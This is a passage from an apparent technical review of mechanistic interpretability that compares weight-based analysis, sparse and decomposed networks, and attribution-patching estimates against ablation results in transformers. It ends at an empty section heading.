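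Elhage and colleagues also used an ablation to justify leaving out paths that run through two attention heads. Such a path arises when a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. Each path looked unimportant in the weights, but there are many of them and they could matter together. To test this, they saved the attention patterns from an ordinary run and held them fixed in further runs. In the first of these, they saved every head's output but kept it out of the residual stream. In the next, they replaced each head's output with the value saved in the previous run, which allowed paths through one head but not through two. Comparing the losses of successive runs showed that the two-head paths had only a small effect.

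Calculations from weights can also be wrong. Elhage and colleagues later found that a bug in their software had distorted the composition scores. The corrected scores showed more interaction between heads than originally reported. For example, two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several of the preceding tokens.

### Channels between heads in GPT-2

The composition score works poorly in a real language model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied it to GPT-2 small on the indirect object task described earlier. Previous experiments had established which heads interact. For example, inhibition heads stop a later "mover" head from copying the repeated name. But these interacting pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

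Merullo and colleagues' solution was to split each head's matrix into simpler pieces by singular value decomposition:

W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, and the singular value sᵢ gives its strength. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pieces, and the residual stream has 768 dimensions.

Scoring the pieces of a head's weight matrix separately can reveal a connection that is easy to miss in the score for the whole matrix. Suppose one head writes to 64 directions and another reads from 64, all with equal strength, and they share exactly one direction while the rest are unrelated. The composition score for the whole matrices is about 0.039, compared with 0.036 for two unrelated heads. For the piece that writes to the shared direction, the score is 0.125.

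Merullo and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. One piece of an inhibition head in layer 8 had a composition score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's pieces. An earlier head that detects repeated tokens communicated with the inhibition heads through only two of its pieces. They then tested the channels by editing the weights. Removing the highest-scoring piece from a single inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, though it had little effect for one of the four heads.

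The channels also helped explain a failure on another task. The model receives a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and has to name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues varied the strengths of three inhibition pieces together. Different regions of this three-dimensional space of strengths made the mover head attend to different list positions. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. Choosing strengths from a suitable region raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%.

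This is good evidence that weights can be used to find where two heads communicate, but weaker evidence that weights are enough on their own, because the researchers started from a circuit that others had mapped by experiment and confirmed the channels by intervention. They do report early results in which the weights alone recovered almost all of that circuit. They found no comparable low-dimensional channel for K-composition, the kind of composition that induction heads use. Their method also has trouble with many newer models, because these encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so no single W_QK applies at every distance between tokens.

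### Layers of neurons

Causal roles are easier to read from the weights of attention heads than from those of MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. MLP layers apply nonlinear functions, so we can't simply multiply matrices through them.

One solution is to build the layer differently. A bilinear layer, as *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes it, multiplies two linear functions of the input together, element by element:

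g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Any output of this layer, or any weighted sum of outputs, has the form xᵀBx for a symmetric matrix B that depends only on the weights. The eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of B then give

xᵀBx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)²

so each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue shows how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. Take a single output x₁x₂. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The output is therefore high when the two inputs agree and low when they disagree, on every possible input, with no on-or-off cases to check.

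Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this decomposition to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and found that a few interpretable eigenvectors often did much of the work. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones. Such layers support the case for reading weights in principle, but they offer no help with a model that someone has already trained with ordinary neurons. (The next section discusses other ways to train or rewrite a network for readability.)

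Each neuron in an ordinary MLP layer has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. Both are as long as a token's embedding, so researchers can compare them with tokens directly. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) took the embedding of "CEO" and searched for the neurons whose weights were closest to it in direction. They tested the result by ablation in models with 355 million to 176 billion parameters. In OPT-6.7B, removing the closest 2% of the input vectors reduced accuracy at naming company CEOs to 7% but left accuracy at naming national capitals at 100%. Removing a random 2% left CEO accuracy at 87%.

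The similarity search found weights that matter but didn't derive their effect, and other results show that similarity can be a poor guide to effect. For toxic language, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues searched with the average embedding of 24 toxic tokens. Removing the closest output vectors made the models noticeably less toxic, but removing the closest input vectors had no significant effect. In OPT-6.7B, removing the output vectors also did damage that the similarity scores didn't indicate. The model became much worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 8.6 to 64.1.

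Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, read the weights of a substitute for the MLP layer. A transcoder is a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP layer while using only a few of its features at a time. Its features connect through the stream in the same way as heads do:

contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its output vector · the later feature's input vector)

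The second factor is a virtual weight and is the same for every input. The WeightLens method looks for tokens and earlier features with unusually large weights into a given feature. It keeps only extreme outliers, because many of the smaller connections are noise, including interference weights (discussed in a later section). It then runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that don't activate the feature.

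WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Its descriptions were about as good as those that other methods produce from large collections of activations. They were clearer but more often missed other inputs that activate the same feature. The method fails on features that depend on context, which dominate the middle layers of the Gemma and Llama models. Its final check uses ordinary activations, so WeightLens requires running the model but not intervening on it. Because it describes the transcoder, its findings apply to the original network only as far as the transcoder imitates that network accurately.

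### Giving the weights to a language model

Billions of weights are too many for people to read, but a machine might be able to read them. In 2026, a team led by Takehi reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could use a small network's weights to identify the game it played. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, examined this sort of claim with Claude Opus 5.5. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave the model every weight as text. The model had no tools or class names and could not run the network.

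The model did well at local arithmetic. One kind of running average in these networks keeps 90% of its old value at each training update. When this average was near 0.729, or 0.9³, the model inferred that training had stopped after about three updates. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, the model identified the dataset with 90% confidence and found a pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

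Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to other output positions without changing what the network computed. Claude found the vehicle group in its new place but labelled the outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and read the output for trees as "frog". By its own account, it examined the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle.

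Most of these results come from single runs. Ahmed also didn't ask the model to calculate an output from an input, which would have been the most direct test of whether it can trace a computation, though following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. The experiment still shows that a correct answer about a famous dataset is poor evidence that someone has read the network. It also shows that the weights determine which pixel patterns raise output 4, but that calling that output "trees" requires knowing what trees look like from above.

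### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer the most rigorous test of when a derivation is shorter than running the model. They write a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number b, and they prove that for any weights

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

The length of the proof is roughly how much calculation the program needs. At one extreme, the program runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy as b. At the other, it calculates nothing and returns zero. A useful proof establishes a high b with little calculation.

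Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers found a simple method in the weights: the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it. At that ratio, the largest number gets 1/(1 + 3/3.44), or about 53%, of the attention even when the other three are all one below it.

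The first short proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Leave positions aside and consider an input with largest number m, final number q and two others, r and s. For some wrong answer, let D(r, s) be the weighted sum of all four numbers' contributions to the wrong logit minus the right one, including the path that skips the head. The weights are the exponentiated attention scores, and the wrong answer loses if D is negative. Because each number adds its own term to the sum,

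D(r, s) = ½ D(r, r) + ½ D(s, s)

If the model is right when both of the other numbers are r, and right when both are s, it must also be right when one is r and the other is s. So the program needs to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers, which is no more than a few hundred thousand cases. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

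Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Attention depends very little on the final number, so the program can group all third numbers that are well below the largest and check only the worst case in each group.

| Proof | Calculation (arithmetic operations) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

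The cubic proof, which derives its result from the weights, takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

The refinement in the last row shows how understanding a model tightens a bound. Suppose two parts of the model contribute y and −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but a program that finds the worst case for each part separately gets 0 + (−10) = −10. If the program uses the fact that the second part depends mainly on y, it can combine that dependence with the first part before finding the worst case. In the real models, this method doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

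Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". The program sets everything the explanation leaves out to the values that would do the most damage, whereas Li and Janson's optimal ablation chooses the value that does the least. If the guaranteed accuracy is still high, the parts the explanation describes are enough to produce that accuracy, whatever the rest does within its possible range. This is a causal claim about sufficiency, and it holds for every input without anyone having run the altered model. The researchers did use experiments to form their explanation, such as setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero and finding that accuracy hardly changed. But the proof would be just as valid if they had guessed the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to assess explanations found by other methods.

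The bounds become loose because many small errors add up. If 100 unexplained terms each contribute 0.1 with a random sign, their total is usually around 1, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 10. In these models, the matrix of attention scores is almost entirely one simple pattern, whose singular value is about 620 times the next largest. Gross and colleagues could replace the whole matrix with that pattern and still obtain a useful bound. When they instead simplified each of the matrices that make it up, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to accumulate in a trained network. If so, an experiment can establish that an omitted part has little effect in cases where no short proof can. Even in their models, which had one layer and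 no MLP, they found no way to prove that the head copies numbers correctly without the heavy computation of multiplying out the full matrices.

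## Networks trained or rewritten so that their weights can be read

Researchers have tried to make a network's weights easier to follow either by training a new network in which most weights are zero or by rewriting an existing network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces. Both methods produce structure that people can read, but researchers have relied on ablation to find or check it.

### Training with most weights at zero

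In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons. A forum post about the method, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, adds that the method leaves no interference weights (useless or harmful connections).

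Gao's team then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss on the task to 0.15 when every other node was fixed at its average value. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes, and a loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

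The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the final token, and the model predicts the matching closing mark.

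Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This mechanism should fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as tokens are added. If an open bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

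Gao's team hopes that researchers will eventually trace circuits like these directly from the connections, without choosing a task first. This looks feasible for the quotation-mark circuit, because its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. The bracket circuit's components have 283, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could easily trace this circuit without data from the task.

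Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. They call these results preliminary.

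### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small, easily understood circuit may not be the one the model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. He then tried to make the pruning method fail.

In Drori's basic task, the model predicts the last word of phrases such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense: "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder, since the real one needed about 10 nodes, but a method that describes what the model does should not have found a circuit for the nonsense task.

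The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the pronoun task, one head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed the queries and keys that produce this pattern, so the head in the pruned circuit attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because pruning had kept only value nodes that respond to names. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

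Another test used sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". Drori pruned on examples with one male and one female name, where either of two rules gives the right pronoun: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule. He ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs followed only the second rule.

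A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggests that this happens because a researcher can choose which components of a large network to delete so that almost any answer remains. Suppose four components add 5, −5, 3 and −2 to the score for some word, which total 1. Deleting the two negative components raises the score to 8, and the remaining two look like a powerful circuit for that word. The rescaling before the unembedding adds to the effect, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. When Drori held the rescaling factors at their values from the ordinary run, the circuits became much larger.

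As Drori says, these results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. The misleading accounts came from the ablations that selected the circuits. Drori also replaced the deleted nodes with zeros, whereas Gao's team used averages. He suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the circuits found with averages needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model, which supports it better than its small size does.

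### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally processes, rather than on a chosen task.

One program sets a single weight to zero, runs the model on a body of text and measures how much the predictions change at each position. It collects the positions that account for 90% of the total change and gives the surrounding text to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions. Each description is a short Python function that is true or false at any position. For one weight, the best function was true when the token was "import" or "from".

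To score a function f, the program measures four losses. L₀ is the ordinary model's loss, and L₁ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_f is the loss when the weight is present only where f is true, and L_not-f is the loss when it is present only where f is false.

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not-f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

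Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight present only where f is true, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.008 with the weight present only where f is false, inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that is always true would score 1 but be uninformative, so f may be true at no more than half of the positions.

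The strictest test scores the chosen function again on ten new samples of text and requires a reliably high average score. The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

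(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match any of these columns for the sparse models.) The absolute rates depend on the method. For example, using a different language model to write the descriptions changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The difference between sparse and dense models is therefore better established than any single percentage.

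Most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. One reason may be that the functions depend mostly on a token and its immediate neighbours, so they cannot express a condition such as being inside an open string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that even a successful description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

A weight "matters" here if ablating it changes the predictions, so the method misses what single ablations miss. In the two-neuron network from the first section (A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − 2A) and y = A + B), the weight from x to A would never matter by this test, because when A is off, B produces the output A would have produced.

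### Rewriting trained weights as a sum of pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from a network that someone has already trained. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads from one direction v and writes to one direction u:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The singular value decomposition described in the previous section has the same form, but it is one of infinitely many exact ways to split a matrix. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix can be split into one piece for each coordinate, or into a piece that reads and writes along (1, 1) and another that does so along (1, −1). If every input is either (x, 0) or (0, x), each input uses only one piece of the first split but both pieces of the second, so the first seems the better description. Parameter decomposition generalises this preference by looking for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible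 needed for any given input.

The methods differ mainly in how they identify the pieces an input needs. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) used attributions, which are estimates calculated from derivatives. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) instead trained a small network to predict the needed pieces, and tested the predictions with random ablations. It also used pieces of single matrices, which require far less computing than components as large as the whole network. Both methods were demonstrated mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire, added adversarial ablation and applied the resulting method, VPD, to a complete language model.

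In VPD, each piece has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the piece, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. A value of 1 means that the piece has to stay. A small network predicts these values from the model's ordinary activations. To test them, VPD multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1:

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

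The output with W′ should be close to the original output for every permitted choice of m. There are too many choices to try them all, so training uses random ones and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible. Three other terms in the training objective keep the total importance low, discourage pieces that are important on many inputs, and shrink the part of the weights that the pieces leave out.

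Requiring the output to stay the same whichever unimportant pieces are on or off rules out decompositions that merely memorise. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as unimportant on all others. It would work perfectly with all the unimportant pieces off, but would reveal nothing about the network. Turning some of them on would add their outputs to the correct one and make the result wrong.

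The requirement also works on the two-neuron network, if we treat each neuron as a piece and set x = 1. Suppose only B is important, so A can have any strength from 0 to 1. With A at strength 0 or 1, y is still 1, but with A at half strength, B stays off and y falls to 0.5, so this proposal fails. The proposal that only A is important passes, because y is 1 at any strength of B. Unlike single ablations, this test identifies the neuron that produces the output.

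If we instead treat each weight as a part, the connection from A to B also counts as important, because without it B would switch on and y would be 2. Causally important parts therefore include those that keep other parts inactive as well as those that produce the output.

### A decomposed language model

Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training, and an average token needed 205 of them. Allowing up to four times as many pieces did not increase the number in use, which suggests that the pieces are not an artefact of the limit.

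Many pieces were easy to interpret, and some revealed structure that is not visible in the attention heads. From the weights, the researchers calculated how strongly each query piece interacts with each key piece at different distances between tokens. They used data only to find the usual sign of each piece's activation. In several heads, one pair interacted most strongly at short distances. This suggested that the heads jointly attend to recent tokens, and ablating the query piece did greatly reduce that attention.

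The decomposition is only partly faithful. The original model's loss was 2.71, and the sum of all the pieces gave 2.72. With only the pieces of non-zero importance switched on, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition did worse in an adversarial test, which searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. The resulting predictions diverged from the original ones by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 25.3 after 160.

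A case study shows how much the explanation of a prediction depends on the choice of ablation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked twice for the pieces that produce this prediction, once with all the other pieces switched off and once with random and adversarial ablation.

| Method of selection | Pieces kept | "her" with the rest off | "her" under adversarial ablation |
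|---|---|---|---|
| Others switched off | 6 | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Of the six pieces, four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to "lost" by predicting a pronoun. Together they are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other computations that would lead to a different word. Both sets of pieces also give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which suggests that they leave out something that normally lowers it.

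The larger account may not always be better. Braun and colleagues note that an adversary with enough freedom can combine random noise from unused parts of the network until the output changes, which would lead to rejecting descriptions that seem correct. The number of parts counted as important therefore depends partly on how hard someone searches for ablations that change the output. Braun and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to demand, but suggest considering which ablations a researcher is likely to make in practice.

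### Whether these methods need ablation

In weight-sparse networks, ablation mainly saves labour. The nine connections of the quotation-mark circuit are in the weights even without pruning, and a researcher could find them by tracing which of the 41 candidates carry a signal on ordinary inputs. Tracing the bracket circuit the same way would take far more work. Tracing might even be more accurate than pruning, since pruning caused the failures that Drori found.

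The descriptions of single weights depend on ablation more deeply, because ablation defines what they describe. Recording where a weight's contribution (its value times the activation it receives) is large would avoid ablation, but a large contribution may make no difference to the output. In the model that Braun and colleagues studied, one query piece is strongly active on most forms of verbs like "is" and "seems", but it usually has causal importance only after words like "it" and "there". Ablation drew attention to this pattern, but the explanation came from the weights and activations, which show that the query piece interacts strongly with two key pieces that respond to those words.

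VPD's definition of a good decomposition includes a requirement on what the model would output under every permitted combination of ablations. In principle, someone could prove from the weights that a decomposition meets this requirement, without running the ablated model, much as the compact proofs in the previous section bound the worst case. No proof of full robustness can exist for this particular decomposition, because the adversarial search has already found combinations that destroy the output.

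Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) find pieces without ablation. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they approximate a weight matrix as a product AB of two factors that are mostly zeros, so each piece reads from and writes to only a few places. They normally choose the factors to preserve the matrix's output on recorded activations, but one version uses the weights alone. The weights-only version stayed closer to the original matrix, while the version with activations better preserved the model's behaviour when the factors were very sparse.

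The approach needs relatively little training text. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, then retrained the non-zero values and reached a final loss of 3.44. A weight-sparse model with the same number of non-zero weights, trained from scratch on about 140 times as much text, reached 3.45.

A sparse factorisation is only one way to divide a matrix. Yan and colleagues also split one of GPT-2's matrices by singular value decomposition and by a random rotation. Both of these splits reproduced the matrix exactly and the sparse one did not, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the sparse pieces. They preferred the sparse pieces because these gave circuits with fewer connections for the same effect on a task, and they measured that effect by ablation. Their comparison with a version of VPD also counted connections, so it does not establish whether the two methods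 divide the network in the same way.

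## Estimating a part's contribution from activations and derivatives

Many researchers run the network normally, record its activations and calculate how much each component contributed. This approach falls between ablating components and reading their roles from the weights alone. Some of these calculations split a sum that the network computed into its terms. Others use derivatives, which give the rate at which the output changes with a component's activation.

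### Adding up direct contributions

Direct logit attribution writes the difference between two logits as a sum of terms, one for each component, using the dot product v · d from the first section. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and three components write to it. The token's embedding adds (1, 0), an attention head adds (2, 0) and an MLP layer adds (0, 4), so the final stream is (3, 4). Dividing the stream by its length, 5, as a simple stand-in for a transformer's normalisation, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the unembedding vectors of the two candidate tokens differ by d = (1, 0), their logits differ by 0.6. The embedding contributes 0.2 of this, the head 0.4 and the MLP layer 0.

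These terms add up exactly only because the divisor stays at 5, though every component helped determine it. The last column shows the effect of subtracting a component from the final stream and recalculating the length.

| Component | Vector added | Direct contribution | Effect with a new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Attention head | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| MLP layer | (0, 4) | 0 | −0.40 |
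| Sum | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.11 |

The MLP layer adds nothing along d, but it makes the residual stream vector longer, which shrinks the other components' contributions. Without the layer, the logits would differ by 1.0.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this discrepancy for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of text. On average, the two figures differed by 49% of the average size of the effect. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a constant divisor, which eliminated the discrepancy but made the model slightly less accurate. They also studied three "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium, which raise or lower all logits by about the same amount and so contribute almost nothing to the difference between any two. Ablating these neurons increased the loss in the original model but not in the version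 without normalisation, because the neurons had acted through the divisor, like the MLP layer in the example.

The discrepancy doesn't necessarily change which components look important. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the two kinds of figure for components that help GPT-2 choose a later year, and found that the figures differed mainly in size.

Contributions that add up correctly can still mislead when large ones cancel. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) examines a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six heads in the third layer wrote roughly the opposite of its output, erasing about 90% of it. The first-layer head's contributions to the gap between the model's top two predictions correlated at −0.70 with the contributions that the erasing heads made in response. On a prompt about the top or bottom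 of a cupboard, the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom", but it appeared to do so just as much when the researchers fed that head unrelated text.

Both sets of contributions were real terms in the sum, but the head's own term was a poor guide to its role. The researchers could detect the erasure from ordinary activations alone, by tracking how much of the head's output remained in the stream after each layer. To test whether the later heads were responding to the early one, they removed its output from the values those heads read. The share remaining after the third layer's attention rose from 12% to 91%. They could also have calculated most of this response from the weights, because once a head's attention pattern is fixed, its output is a linear function of what it reads, apart from the rescaling.

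### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

Direct contributions to the logits leave out whatever a component does through later components. Attribution patching includes these effects by estimating the result of activation patching. If a is the component's ordinary activation, a′ is its activation on a second input and m is the measure of the output, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

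Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates derivatives during training, gives ∂m/∂a for every component in one backward pass. Estimating every component's contribution takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, whereas activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each component (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*).

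The estimate is exact if m changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′. It fails in the two-neuron network, where A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(x − 2A) and y = A + B. At x = 1, the derivative of y with respect to A is 1, so the estimated effect of changing A from 1 to 0 is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. The actual effect is 0, because B rises from 0 to 1 as A falls from 0.5 to 0.

Integrated gradients replaces the single derivative with an average along a path:

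estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂m/∂a between a and a′)

As A falls from 1 to 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second. The average is 0, which gives the correct removal effect. With enough steps, this method always matches the patch because it adds up the small changes along the path.

But the result depends on which path the researcher chooses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a widely used version, EAP-IG, that gradually changes the network's input instead of the component. In the two-neuron network, x falls from 1 to 0 and A falls with it. B stays off throughout, so the derivative stays at 1 and the estimate is −1 again. Integrated gradients therefore gives A's removal effect when theِ component is changed directly, but gives A's direct contribution with the sign reversed when the input is changed.

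### How well the estimates match measured effects

The single-derivative estimate is often too small when a component is saturated, so that small changes to its input barely affect its output. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 5. Softmax gives the first token 0.993 of the attention, and the derivative of this share with respect to the score difference is 0.0066. If a patch changes the difference from 5 to −5, the share falls by 0.987, but the estimated fall is 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that EAP-IG reduces this problem by including derivatives from points where the response is not flat.

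*AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention and cancellation as reasons why attribution patching misses important components. As an example of cancellation, suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.95, so its total effect is 0.05. If the estimate exaggerates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a general formula for the error. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to the activation,

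measured effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

They found that this curvature comes mainly from how later layers respond to the patch. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

One can correct an estimate by adding ½ δᵀHδ or, for a large patch, by splitting the change into several steps and correcting each separately. Zhang and Wang tested both corrections against activation patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects, they expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Without correction, this error ranged from 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. Four of these combinations show how much the corrections can vary.

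| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

In the third row, the patches were so large that the curvature at the starting point was misleading, and a single correction doubled the error. Nothing helped much in the last row. Integrated gradients would match the patch with enough steps, so ten may have been too few, unless something besides curvature also contributed to the error.

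Errors of this size can change which components a researcher investigates. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its measured effect on the indirect object task. Attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Accuracy in one model also doesn't reliably predict accuracy in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in their version of GPT-2 small without normalisation, which had seemed a likely cause of such failures.

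In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) used a small number of real patches to improve the other estimates. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so they patched a representative sample of neurons and shifted the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They spent the rest of their 256 patches per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates. This reduced the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on neurons with large estimates. They also learned each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and corrected for it. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% on the indirect object task in one model. Learned corrections therefore need to be checked with more patches.

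### The cost of deleting a weight

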